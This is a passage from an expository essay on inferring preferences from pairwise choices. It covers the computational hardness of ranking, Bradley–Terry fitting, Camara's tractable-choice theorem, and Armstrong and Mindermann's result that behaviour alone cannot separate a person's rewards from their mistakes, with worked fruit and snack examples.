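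Economists face the same obstacle with shopping data. Shiozawa proves in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* that it is NP-hard to compute one standard index of how inconsistent a shopper's purchases are.

### Nearly consistent tables are easier

These results are about the worst case. If a table has no cycles, counting each option's wins gives the ranking. If it has cycles that reversing a few choices would remove, the elicitor can find those choices by trial. At least one choice in any cycle of three must be reversed, so the elicitor tries reversing each of the three in turn, looks for another cycle of three, and repeats. If five reversals are enough, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences to try, however many options there are.

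It also helps if the cycles are confined to small groups. Suppose twenty options fall into four groups of five, and the chooser takes every option in a higher group over every option in a lower one. The elicitor can then rank each group separately, trying 120 rankings per group, or 480 in total.

Madarasi gives an exact threshold for data that combine several complete rankings. If more than two-thirds of the rankings agree about every pair, the majority choices have no cycles and form the only best ranking. Suppose x is above y in more than two-thirds of the rankings, and y is above z in more than two-thirds. Then both are true in more than a third of the rankings, which therefore place x above z. Fewer than two-thirds can place z above x, so the large majority for this pair must favour x. If agreement is allowed to be as low as exactly two-thirds, finding the best ranking is NP-hard. The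 person with three moods, whose majorities formed a cycle, was exactly at this threshold.

### Getting close to the best ranking

An elicitor who can't find a best ranking may accept one that is nearly as good. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a method that, for any ε above zero, finds a ranking whose expected number of contradictions is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. If the minimum is 100 and ε is 0.1, the expected number is at most 110. For a fixed ε, the running time grows polynomially with the number of options, but it grows extremely fast as ε shrinks, so the result is mainly theoretical.

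The method starts with a rough ranking and moves one option at a time as long as this reduces the number of contradictions. In the fruit table, it might start with pear, apple, fig, plum, kiwi, which contradicts three choices. Moving the apple to the top reduces this to two. The method then repeatedly splits the ranking into an upper and a lower part, and for each part it also tries a sampling method whose error is a small fraction of the number of pairs. If the table is very inconsistent, this error is small compared with the minimum number of contradictions. If the table is nearly consistent, the rough ranking is already close to the best possible, so splitting it adds few contradictions.

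The guarantee requires an answer for every pair. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy point out that if pairs can be missing, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a ranking with less than about 1.36 times the minimum number of contradictions. The guarantee also covers only the number of contradictions, and two rankings with the same number can disagree about many pairs. The two best rankings of the five fruits disagree about four of the ten pairs.

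### Counting wins and fitting strengths

Counting wins is much simpler. In the fruit table, it puts the pear first and the kiwi last, with the apple, fig and plum tied in between. However we break the tie, the ranking contradicts three or four choices. It also puts the apple in the middle, which neither of the best rankings does.

Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, prove that ranking options by their number of wins contradicts at most five times as many choices as the best ranking, the one that contradicts the fewest. Suppose the best ranking contradicts B choices. For each option, compare the number of options ranked above it with the number that beat it. These numbers would be equal if there were no contradictions, and each contradiction adds at most 1 to the difference for each of the two options involved, so the differences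 add up to at most 2B. Ranking by wins makes this total as small as possible, so its total is also at most 2B. The differences between each option's positions in the two rankings therefore add up to at most 4B. Two rankings can't disagree about more pairs than this total, so ranking by wins contradicts at most B + 4B = 5B choices.

Some large tables come arbitrarily close to this limit. For the five fruits, the limit is ten contradictions, but the table has only ten pairs, so the limit guarantees nothing.

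Another common approach is to fit a Bradley–Terry model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that if every pair has the same number of answers, the fitted strengths rank the options by their number of wins. For the fruit table, the fitted strengths are about 2.5 for the pear, 1 for the apple, fig and plum, and 0.4 for the kiwi.

The two methods can differ if the elicitor asks about some pairs more often than others. Suppose the elicitor repeats the choice between the plum and the kiwi nine more times, and the chooser takes the plum every time. The plum now has eleven wins and the pear still has three, so counting wins puts the plum first. The fitted model still puts the pear first, with a strength of about 2.7 to the plum's 1.8, because repeated wins over the kiwi are mostly evidence that the kiwi is weak. The rankings with the fewest contradictions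 are the same two as before.

A Bradley–Terry model also has trouble with perfectly consistent data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes Ford's condition that, however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten one in the other. If the table has no cycles, the top option never loses, so the fit keeps improving as that option's estimated strength grows without limit. Adding a small fraction of a win to every entry solves this problem.

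The best method depends on what the elicitor wants to know. Counting contradictions gives every answer equal weight, and a few wrong answers about one fruit can move that fruit from the top of the ranking to the bottom. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) finds that counting wins is both simple and statistically optimal for recovering an ordering from noisy comparisons. So an elicitor with little computing power may lose little by counting wins.

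### When the chooser can't work out the options

Suppose a shop offers three boxes of food. One weighs 6 kg and is worth £30 to the chooser, and the other two each weigh 5 kg and are worth £24. The chooser can have either £40 in cash or whatever boxes fit in a bag that holds 10 kg. They fill the bag in their head, starting with the box worth the most per kilogram. This is the 6 kg box, and neither of the others fits with it, so the bag seems to be worth £30 and they take the cash. But the two smaller boxes would have fitted together, and they are worth £48.

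If the elicitor then offers the two smaller boxes or £40, the chooser takes the boxes. They take the bag over the boxes, since they could fill it with the same boxes or something better. Their choices now form a cycle, with the cash chosen over the bag, the bag over the boxes, and the boxes over the cash, although their tastes are consistent.

Filling the bag is an example of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard. Three boxes have eight possible combinations, but forty have more than a trillion. Peter Bossaerts, Carsten Murawski and colleagues have given people knapsack problems in the laboratory and found that they do worse on the ones that are harder for computers.

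How hard a choice is therefore depends on how the elicitor describes the options. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) gives the example of an investor who can buy a share in a company with many subsidiaries. If the company lists the possible profits of each subsidiary, the choice is fairly simple. If it says only that profits will be high when a certain delivery problem has a short enough route, the investor has to solve that problem to know what the share is worth.

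### Camara's theorem

Camara's main result applies even when every option has a clear description. The chooser faces many decisions at once, such as how much to buy of each product in a supermarket. The menus include all pairs of lotteries and "product menus", in which the chooser makes a separate choice for each of n components. With two possibilities per component, the menu's description grows in proportion to n, but the number of combinations is 2ⁿ.

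Camara calls choices rational if they maximise expected utility, and tractable if some algorithm can produce them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Tractability is a weak requirement, since it allows many methods that are far too slow for any person.

Suppose also that the components are interchangeable, as income from different investments might be. Theorem 1 shows that if choices are rational and tractable, and if P ≠ NP, then the utility function must have the form

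u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems. It is unproved, but Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

Someone with this kind of utility function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This would be a strange way for many people to behave. For example, an investor who cares only about total income must be indifferent to risk to have such a utility function.

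To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose a chooser can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so their utility is 1 if any fruit arrives and 0 if none does. For each fruit, they choose whether it arrives on heads or tails of the same coin toss. With two fruits, they should choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees a fruit. Someone who decides about each fruit separately may choose heads for both and get nothing half the time.

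Now suppose there are many equally likely events instead of a coin toss, and hundreds of fruits, each with two possible delivery plans. The chooser wants at least one fruit to arrive in as many events as possible. Camara shows that choosing the plans is as hard as an NP-hard logic puzzle in which the solver sets switches to make as many statements as possible true. Each statement has a form like "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". The switches correspond to fruits and the statements to events. Similar arguments work for every utility function in which the components are interchangeable but don't simply add up.

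Choices between two fully described lotteries remain easy, because the chooser only has to calculate two expected utilities. An elicitor could therefore use pairs to learn exactly how much this chooser values having at least one fruit, and still wrongly predict what they would choose from a large product menu. If a chooser satisfies Sen's conditions, their choices from pairs determine their choices from every menu, but a chooser with limited computing power may not satisfy those conditions.

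If the components aren't interchangeable, a more flexible kind of bracketing is possible. Someone might decide separately, for each place they could live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat, and only then choose where to live. Camara shows that rational and tractable choices must follow a pattern like this, in which only a limited number of decisions depend on each other. The proof needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis.

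The standard definition of rationality requires a chooser to maximise expected utility on every menu, including the hardest. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a method that takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. Camara agrees that a sensible person would give up after a minute and pick something reasonable, but points out that this person no longer meets the definition.

For many objectives, a chooser with limited computing power does better by violating the expected utility axioms. Under another standard conjecture, no tractable method whose choices fit expected utility can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, while some tractable methods that violate the axioms can guarantee half. So a chooser who violates the axioms may still be pursuing a consistent goal with a good shortcut. And even if the choices fit expected utility perfectly, the utility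 function they reveal may describe the shortcut rather than the goal.

People often bracket their choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) ran experiments on investing, dividing money between people and shopping. Narrow bracketing best described 73% of their subjects, while 14% were best described as considering the decisions together. This fits Camara's prediction but isn't strong evidence for the explanation. The theorem is about how the computation needed grows with the number of decisions, and people may bracket a handful of decisions for other reasons, such as not noticing that they are connected.

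### Why purchases can't reveal a hard calculation

A shopper with a budget and goods that come in whole units also faces a kind of knapsack problem. This seems to count against the economic theory that shoppers maximise utility. Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman replied to this argument in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011). They proved that if a finite record of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise, so the record can never show that the shopper must have solved a hard problem.

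This is consistent with Camara's theorem, which constrains how choices vary across an unlimited collection of menus. As Camara points out, an algorithm can always store the best choice for each menu on a finite list, so requiring choices to be tractable rules out nothing on such a list. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman's result is specific to consumer purchases. It shows that computational hardness alone is no reason to reject consumer theory, but it doesn't show that the shopper actually has the easy-to-maximise utility function, or that this function would predict what they buy next.

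### What unlimited computing would leave open

With unlimited computing power, an elicitor could list every ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. For the five fruits, the list would have two rankings, one with the apple first and one with it last, and no further calculation would show which is the chooser's. The elicitor would need more answers, such as repeated choices between the apple and each of the other fruits.

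Computing power can't replace missing answers either. Suppose the elicitor had never asked about the apple and the kiwi. The ranking apple, pear, fig, plum, kiwi would then contradict only one of the nine remaining choices, and every other ranking would contradict at least two. That ranking would be the single best one, and the elicitor could not have calculated that one more question would produce a tie.

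Giving the elicitor a powerful computer doesn't help the chooser either. If the elicitor knew what each box of food was worth to the chooser, it could work out that the bag was worth £48 and that taking £40 was probably a mistake. But someone who dislikes carrying heavy bags might also take the cash, which would produce the same entry in the table.

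## Whether complete behaviour can separate preferences from systematic mistakes

Repeating the choice between £40 and the bag of food doesn't show whether taking the cash is a mistake. Someone who always makes the same mistake when working out how to pack the bag will take the cash every time, and so will someone who dislikes carrying heavy bags.

Random slips average out if the chooser picks the better option more than half the time, which Chambers and colleagues assumed. But if misleading packaging makes someone pick the better of two options only 40% of the time, the chance that a majority of a thousand independent answers favours the better option is less than one in 100 million. Collecting more answers would then make the elicitor more confident in the wrong ranking.

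### The easy goal inference problem

In Christiano's "easy goal inference problem", the elicitor has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. This table contains far more than a choice table, since it covers every menu and every wording of every question, and includes everything the person would say if asked what they wanted. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants." Christiano considers this wide open, and thinks it would be hard even for a simple person in a toy world.

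A complete table of an agent's choices is enough to imitate the agent, but improving on those choices also requires a model of the agent's errors. For example, an assistant with a perfect model of a beginner's chess moves can only play like the beginner. To play better on the beginner's behalf, it has to assume that the beginner wants to win and that the losing moves are mistakes.

Predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models, can't settle which error model is right, because "wants to win but plays badly" and "wants to lose and plays well" can predict the same moves. Most error models in use are simple, such as random choice with a bias towards better actions. Christiano doubts that people are rational agents plus noise, since evolution shaped human decisions through many interacting processes. Asking what the brain optimises might well give the answer "reproductive success",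 which wouldn't identify the person's own preferences.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this difficulty. They describe a chooser by a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the chooser's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The elicitor knows the behaviour completely and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

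Suppose a chooser always takes an apple over a pear. At least three kinds of planner could be responsible.

| Planner | What it does | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| rational | takes the fruit with the higher reward | apple higher |
| anti-rational | takes the fruit with the lower reward | pear higher |
| indifferent | takes the apple whatever the rewards are | any |

If we leave out ties, there are two possible reward orders and four possible planners: take the better fruit, take the worse fruit, always take the apple, and always take the pear. Four of the eight combinations lead the agent to take the apple. The apple is better in two of these and the pear in the other two. An elicitor who started with all eight equally likely therefore learns nothing about which fruit is better from seeing the agent take the apple. The same holds for any finite set of options, because every reward function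 has the same number of planners that produce the observed behaviour from it.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the behaviour (Theorem 1). The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

Other kinds of ambiguity about rewards are less serious. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no decision, and an elicitor who has watched a perfectly rational chooser in too few situations can watch them in more. But new situations may not help to separate preferences from systematic mistakes. If the chooser takes a pear with a penny over a plain pear, they may be rational and like money, or anti-rational and dislike it. An elicitor who assumes that people like money can rule out the second explanation, but can't conclude that the chooser is rational about fruit without also assuming that the same planner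 handles both.

Being cautious doesn't solve the problem either. A helper with no idea which fruit the chooser prefers can hand over the apple and risk being completely wrong, or toss a coin and be wrong half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that the coin toss is about the best anyone can do, because every strategy has an expected loss of at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function.

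### Why simplicity does not favour the intended split

An anti-rational chooser seems absurd, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists do this whenever they draw a straight line through points that a zigzag would also fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three splits that nobody would accept:

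- The planner follows the recorded behaviour whatever the rewards, and every reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the chooser actually does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the chooser actually does and 0 for everything else.

Each of these splits needs a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines. No split can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. So all three are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that makes these basic operations short. Adding a penalty for running time doesn't exclude them, since the planner in the first split takes about as long to run as the program for the behaviour.

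A similar argument shows that simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. If the sign of every reward in the split the elicitor hopes to find is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before it starts, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is only a few symbols longer.

Both results show only that the bad splits are nearly as short as the best one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the intended split happened to be the shortest, and reversing it took 20 extra bits, the intended split would be about a million times more probable than its reversal. But if the intended split is a thousand bits longer than the three bad ones, its probability is negligible.

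Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended split between preferences and mistakes takes much longer to describe than the simplest split that fits the behaviour. Their main argument is that the intended split has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and seemed to affect chocolate more than wine. A complete record of behaviour includes what people would pay after seeing each number, but not how much of the payment is a mistake. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are mistakes, and that nobody has yet found a simple method of identifying them.

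This isn't conclusive, because a split between goals and imperfect ways of pursuing them can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people really do have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the most compact description of what they do might include both. Still, length would be a strange basis for deciding which way someone's preferences run, since whether "take the highest" is a shorter program than "take the lowest" depends on the programming language, not on the chooser.

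Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring an agent's preferences needs "normative assumptions" about its rewards or mistakes, which behaviour alone can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

### What comparisons leave open when the errors are known

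Most research on learning rewards avoids the problem by assuming a particular planner. Some ambiguity remains even then, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their options are trajectories, or sequences of steps through an environment. The chooser compares trajectories by the total reward of their steps, with later rewards counting for less.

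Suppose the chooser makes Bradley–Terry errors of a known size, and the elicitor can ask for unlimited comparisons between any pieces of trajectory, including single steps. The choice probabilities then determine the reward of every possible step. For example, if the chooser takes one piece over another 73% of the time, the first piece's total reward may be exactly 1 higher. Error-free comparisons reveal less than these noisy ones, whose errors help only because the elicitor knows their exact form. Without errors, the choices give only the order of the totals, so the elicitor can never tell a reward function from one with every reward doubled.

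If the chooser compares only whole trajectories, the elicitor can't tell where along the way the reward falls. Consider a walk from home through a park to a café, where the second step counts half as much as the first. Rewards of 3 for reaching the park and 6 for going on to the café total 3 + 3 = 6, and rewards of 5 and 2 also total 5 + 1 = 6. If we add 2 to every step into the park and subtract 4 from every step out of it, every walk from home to the café keeps its total. This change is called potential shaping, and it usually does no harm because the best route stays the same.

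Watching what someone does can leave more serious gaps in our knowledge of their preferences than asking them to compare options. Suppose someone regularly chooses to toss a fair coin that yields an apple on heads and a plum on tails. A reward of 1 for the apple and 0 for the plum gives an average of 0.5, and so does the reverse. If the coin later lands heads 90% of the time, the two reward functions give averages of 0.9 and 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that actions in one environment can leave the reward function almost completely unconstrained in another that works differently. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) therefore starts from all the reward functions that fit the data equally well, and proposes an approach that is robust to this ambiguity.

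All of this assumes that the elicitor has the right error model, and according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard ones are wrong in most applications. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines one way they can be wrong. In this model, the log odds of taking one option over another are

default + attention × difference in value.

The default includes the effects of habit and of the order of the options. Attention measures how much of the difference in value the chooser notices, and it can vary from pair to pair. If someone takes an apple over a pear 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1. With full attention, the apple might be better by 1 with no default, the two might be equally good with a default of 1 towards the apple, or the pear might be better by 1 with a default of 2 towards the apple. Xing shows that defaults can make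 any values fit any choice probabilities. If there are no defaults, the option chosen more often is the better one, but the elicitor can't tell how much better because they don't know how much attention the chooser paid.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose the true order is apple, pear, plum. Out of 100 answers for each pair, the apple beats the pear and the plum 60 times each, while the pear beats the plum 88 times because that difference is easy to see. The apple has 120 wins and the pear has 128, so the fitted model puts the pear first. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, Xing found more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce. No single set of Bradley–Terry strengths can represent that structure.

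The chooser may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who does almost as well over time as if they had always taken the best action. In general, their behaviour reveals only their favourite action in each situation, not how they rank the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from results of this kind that a learned reward can be useful for training an AI system, but doesn't measure anyone's welfare without further assumptions about what it represents.

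### Evidence about mistakes

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann rejects the premise that behaviour is the only evidence. Their own paper gives an example in which opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a strong hand, and decides to call. She may want to win the money and think that Bob probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand.

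An elicitor who could see how Alice decides might be able to tell her preferences from her mistakes. She seems to want the money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, but she seems to want to lose if she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the elicitor knows what each part of the process represents. For a computer program, that means trusting the variable names, and a brain has none. Xing suggests more accessible evidence, such as response times and where people look, which can help show whether a comparison was hard because the options were close or because the difference was hidden.

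Situations where the goal is hardly in doubt can also provide evidence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that we can reasonably assume a player who is serving wants to win the game, which lets us infer the player's beliefs from how they serve. Similarly, in the bag of food example, the elicitor could pay people according to the value of the bag they pack and see whether they still start with the box worth the most per kilogram. If they do, and lose money by it, they probably make the same mistake when packing for themselves.

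People usually seem to detect mistakes this way, and it can be convincing. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the elicitor assumes that people want the money and that they pack the same way in both cases. But most people would find these assumptions much easier to accept than the idea that someone wants to waste space in a bag.

### Specifying the mistakes in advance

Theorem 1 needs the planner to be any rule at all. An elicitor who rejects that premise can assume a particular form of error and see whether the data determine the rest. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, do this with the popular idea that people have a fast, automatic way of deciding and a slow, deliberate one. With probability α the chooser deliberates and takes the best option on the menu. Otherwise they choose automatically, taking each option with a probability proportional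 to its weight, which may reflect how familiar or eye-catching it is:

p(x, menu) = α × (1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × w(x) / (total weight of the menu).

If the model is right, choice probabilities from menus of two and three determine α, the deliberate ranking and the weights, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Choices from pairs alone may not be enough, as the example of Ruth and Omar shows. Both deliberate 20% of the time. Ruth ranks the apple first, the pear second and the plum last, but plums catch her eye, so her weights are 1 for the apple, 1 for the pear and 3 for the plum. Omar ranks the plum first, the apple second and the pear last, and his weights are equal.

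| Choice | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| apple over pear | 60% | 60% |
| plum over apple | 60% | 60% |
| plum over pear | 60% | 60% |
| apple from all three | 36% | 27% |
| pear from all three | 16% | 27% |
| plum from all three | 48% | 47% |

The plum is Ruth's least preferred fruit and Omar's favourite, yet their choices from pairs are identical and differ only on the menu of three. Ruth usually takes the plum over fruits she ranks higher, so an elicitor who infers her ranking from her majority choices will get it wrong. An elicitor can still recover her ranking by using the right model of her errors.

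Masatlioglu and Vu list five conditions on choice probabilities that hold exactly when the model fits, so data can refute it. The model also fitted one set of data on choices over time better than several standard models did. But a good fit doesn't establish that the deliberate ranking is what the person wants. They point out that the same formula describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise picks automatically. In that case, the elicitor would recover the adviser's ranking.

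When two error models are both plausible, the elicitor may be able to design a test to tell them apart. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a diner mistakes half of all bad meals for good ones. Two restaurants that are good 40% and 20% of the time will then seem good 70% and 60% of the time. An unbiased diner would choose in exactly the same way if the true rates were 70% and 60%, so the observer cannot detect the bias, however many choices they see.

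Confirmation bias works differently, because the more a diner expects a good meal, the more likely they are to excuse a bad one. If an observer arranges a run of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant, an unbiased diner will give up on the place, while a biased one will keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run distinguishes the two with as little error as the observer wants, if the diner's initial expectations were high enough. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on expectations. For example, someone who overlooks some good meals but recognises every bad one will respond to the run as an unbiased diner would.

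Another way to limit the planner is to limit the task. Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. To help someone drive from one place to another, we can assume that they want to arrive safely and that swerving is an accident. The elicitor then doesn't need one account of the person's mistakes that covers everything they do. This approach works less well for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread too widely for a simple error model to be credible.

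### Keeping only the rankings that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, reject the premise that we need to know the goals behind someone's choices to judge what is better for them, and treat the choices themselves as a guide to welfare. Their data are a person's choices from each menu under different "ancillary conditions", which may affect what the person picks but aren't part of what they get, such as the order of the options or the time of the decision. One way to identify these conditions is to ask what would change if somebody else made the decision. If someone else chose a red car for you, it would still be red, but it would no longer be true that you chose it this morning.

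In their theory, x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition. Suppose someone's choices follow the ranking apple, pear, fig, plum in the morning and pear, apple, fig, plum in the evening. The theory then ranks every pair except the apple and the pear. If all the choices satisfy the standard axioms and don't depend on the conditions, "unambiguously better" is the same as the ordinary revealed preference relation.

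This relation can't contain a cycle if the data include every finite menu. If it did, the person would have to choose something from a menu of all the options in the cycle. Whatever they chose, the menu would also contain an unambiguously better option, and by definition the person never chooses an option when an unambiguously better one is available.

The argument fails for a table that contains only pairs. If someone chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple, the relation has a cycle. If the table also includes their choice of the apple from all three, the cycle disappears. The apple still ranks above the pear and the pear above the plum, but the apple and the plum are now unranked because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

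Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation ranks more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. This appeals to a policymaker who doesn't want to be paternalistic, but it limits what the method can do about mistakes. If someone takes the £40 over the bag in every condition, the cash counts as unambiguously better. If they take the bag after somebody shows them how to pack it, and we count this as another condition, the two options become unranked. To conclude that the bag is better, the elicitor has to leave out the choices made without help. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, but they want explicit and preferably objective reasons for it. Those reasons would be assumptions about mistakes, which the method was meant to avoid.

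### If there is no hidden preference

The most radical reply is that no single split of a person's behaviour into wants and mistakes is correct, so the elicitor is looking for something that doesn't exist. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. A planner and a reward function may be just a convenient way of describing a person, and people may construct many of their preferences only when someone asks about them.

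Bernheim and Rangel take a similar view of preferences in economics, calling them "clever analytic constructs" that help to organise and predict choices. Robert Sugden goes further in a 2004 paper, which Bernheim and Rangel cite as rejecting choice as a basis for judging welfare. He defends consumer sovereignty without assuming that people have coherent preferences. He values people's opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, so nobody has to work out which of their choices were mistakes.

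This would explain why unlimited data don't solve the easy goal inference problem, but the theorem would explain it too, even if everyone had definite preferences. The failure to find a unique split is therefore weak evidence that no correct split exists. If none does, an assistant that can do more than imitate someone still has to decide which parts of their behaviour to improve on, and it needs a reason other than correctness for its decision.

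The answer may also differ from one choice to another. Someone who takes £40 because they overlooked two boxes that fit together would probably call it a mistake as soon as they saw the boxes in the bag. But however much the elicitor knows about this person, they may have no preference between Cork and Ayr. An elicitor who treats both cases alike will either miss a mistake or invent a preference.

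## Experiments that repeat choices or cover every pair

People can fill in a complete choice table when the set of options is small. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, used 17 snacks, which make 136 pairs. Each of 31 people saw every pair once and chose which snack they would rather eat at the end of the experiment, which produced 31 complete tables and 4,216 answers.

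Because nobody answered any pair twice, the tables alone don't show how stable the answers were. A second task gives some evidence, because it asked the same people ten times per snack whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers chocolate bar. According to Si, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times for both Fruit Snacks and M&M's. Someone with a 90% chance of saying yes each time would say yes all ten times only about a third of the time, so most of these people probably wavered very little about these two snacks.

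### Predicting the pairs from response times

Clithero wanted to know whether response times help predict choices that people had not yet made. The yes–no answers alone predict some of them. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the chocolate bar and the bar to M&M's, so they should take Fruit Snacks over M&M's. Six had the opposite pattern. But seven people always preferred both snacks to the bar and four always preferred the bar to both, so their answers don't show which snack they like better.

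Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's method uses response times to fill this gap. If someone prefers both snacks to the bar, the method predicts that they will take the one they said yes to more quickly. The published version of *Time Will Tell* measures speed by the time at which half of all the repetitions have ended in a yes. If someone said yes eight times out of ten, this is the time of their fifth-fastest yes. The reason for this choice is that, with symmetric noise, the snack's lead over the bar is above its average on half of all occasions. These occasions produce the fastest yeses, so the fifth-fastest comes when the lead is about average. (The cut-off described earlier, a fraction (1 − p)/p of the yeses, corresponds to twice the average lead, so in theory it puts the snacks in the same order.)

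Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that the method predicted 81% of the snack choices correctly. They also applied it to two sets of choices between lotteries, where it predicted 76% and 72% of new choices correctly. Standard methods, which fit a utility function of a particular form, predicted at most 60% and 59%. This is good evidence that response times contain information about preferences between options that the chooser has not yet compared. The advantage disappeared when the researchers predicted how often people would choose each lottery, which requires the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair.

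### One table from 31 people

Researchers often pool such data and treat the share of people who chose each option as one chooser's probability of choosing it. In Clithero's data, 26 of the 31 people (84%) took KitKat over M&M's, 18 (58%) took M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 19 (61%) took KitKat over Fruit Snacks. These shares violate strong stochastic transitivity. Si checked every set of three, four and five snacks for similar violations.

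| Snacks in the set | Number of sets | Violate strong version | Violate moderate version | Violate weak version | Differences between people can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 680 | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 2,380 | 85.6% | 32.4% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 6,188 | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |

Some of these violations are probably due to chance. With 31 people, a share has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so the shares for two pairs can easily come out in the wrong order.

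The last column shows that a population of people who each satisfy strong stochastic transitivity could have produced the shares for all of these sets. This explanation fits the data better than weak stochastic transitivity does, even though it is more restrictive. For five options, Si calculates that differences between people can explain only 4.8% of all possible tables of choice probabilities, while 11.7% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

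The result is less surprising given that the same 31 people answered every pair. If each of them had answered in line with a ranking, the pooled shares would be an average of 31 rankings, and differences between people would be enough to explain them. So although the pooled shares provide no evidence that some snacks were harder to compare than others, they don't show that all were equally easy to compare.

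The yes–no task gives more direct evidence that people's tastes differed, since nine people ranked Fruit Snacks above the chocolate bar and M&M's below it, while six did the reverse. Si also used this task to test the hypothesis that everyone's preferences went in the same direction, and rejected it (p < 0.001).

Some of the pooled shares even form a cycle. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 people to 13. This could happen without anyone having a cycle or wavering:

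| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | M&M's, Fruit Snacks, Reese's |
| 8 | Fruit Snacks, Reese's, M&M's |
| 7 | Reese's, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 3 | M&M's, Reese's, Fruit Snacks |
| 3 | Reese's, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |
| 2 | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, Reese's |

The cycle might also be due to chance. If 31 people each tossed a coin, the results would split 18 to 13 or more unevenly nearly half the time.

Si found much the same in a larger perception experiment by Prashnani and colleagues. They made 15 distorted versions of each of 40 images and asked people which of two versions looked more like the original. Each of the 4,800 pairs received 40 answers. About 30% of the sets of three violated strong stochastic transitivity, but differences between people could explain all but 0.1% of them. The public data don't show which answers came from the same person, so they can't be used to check this explanation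 by looking at individuals.

### The dispute over cycles

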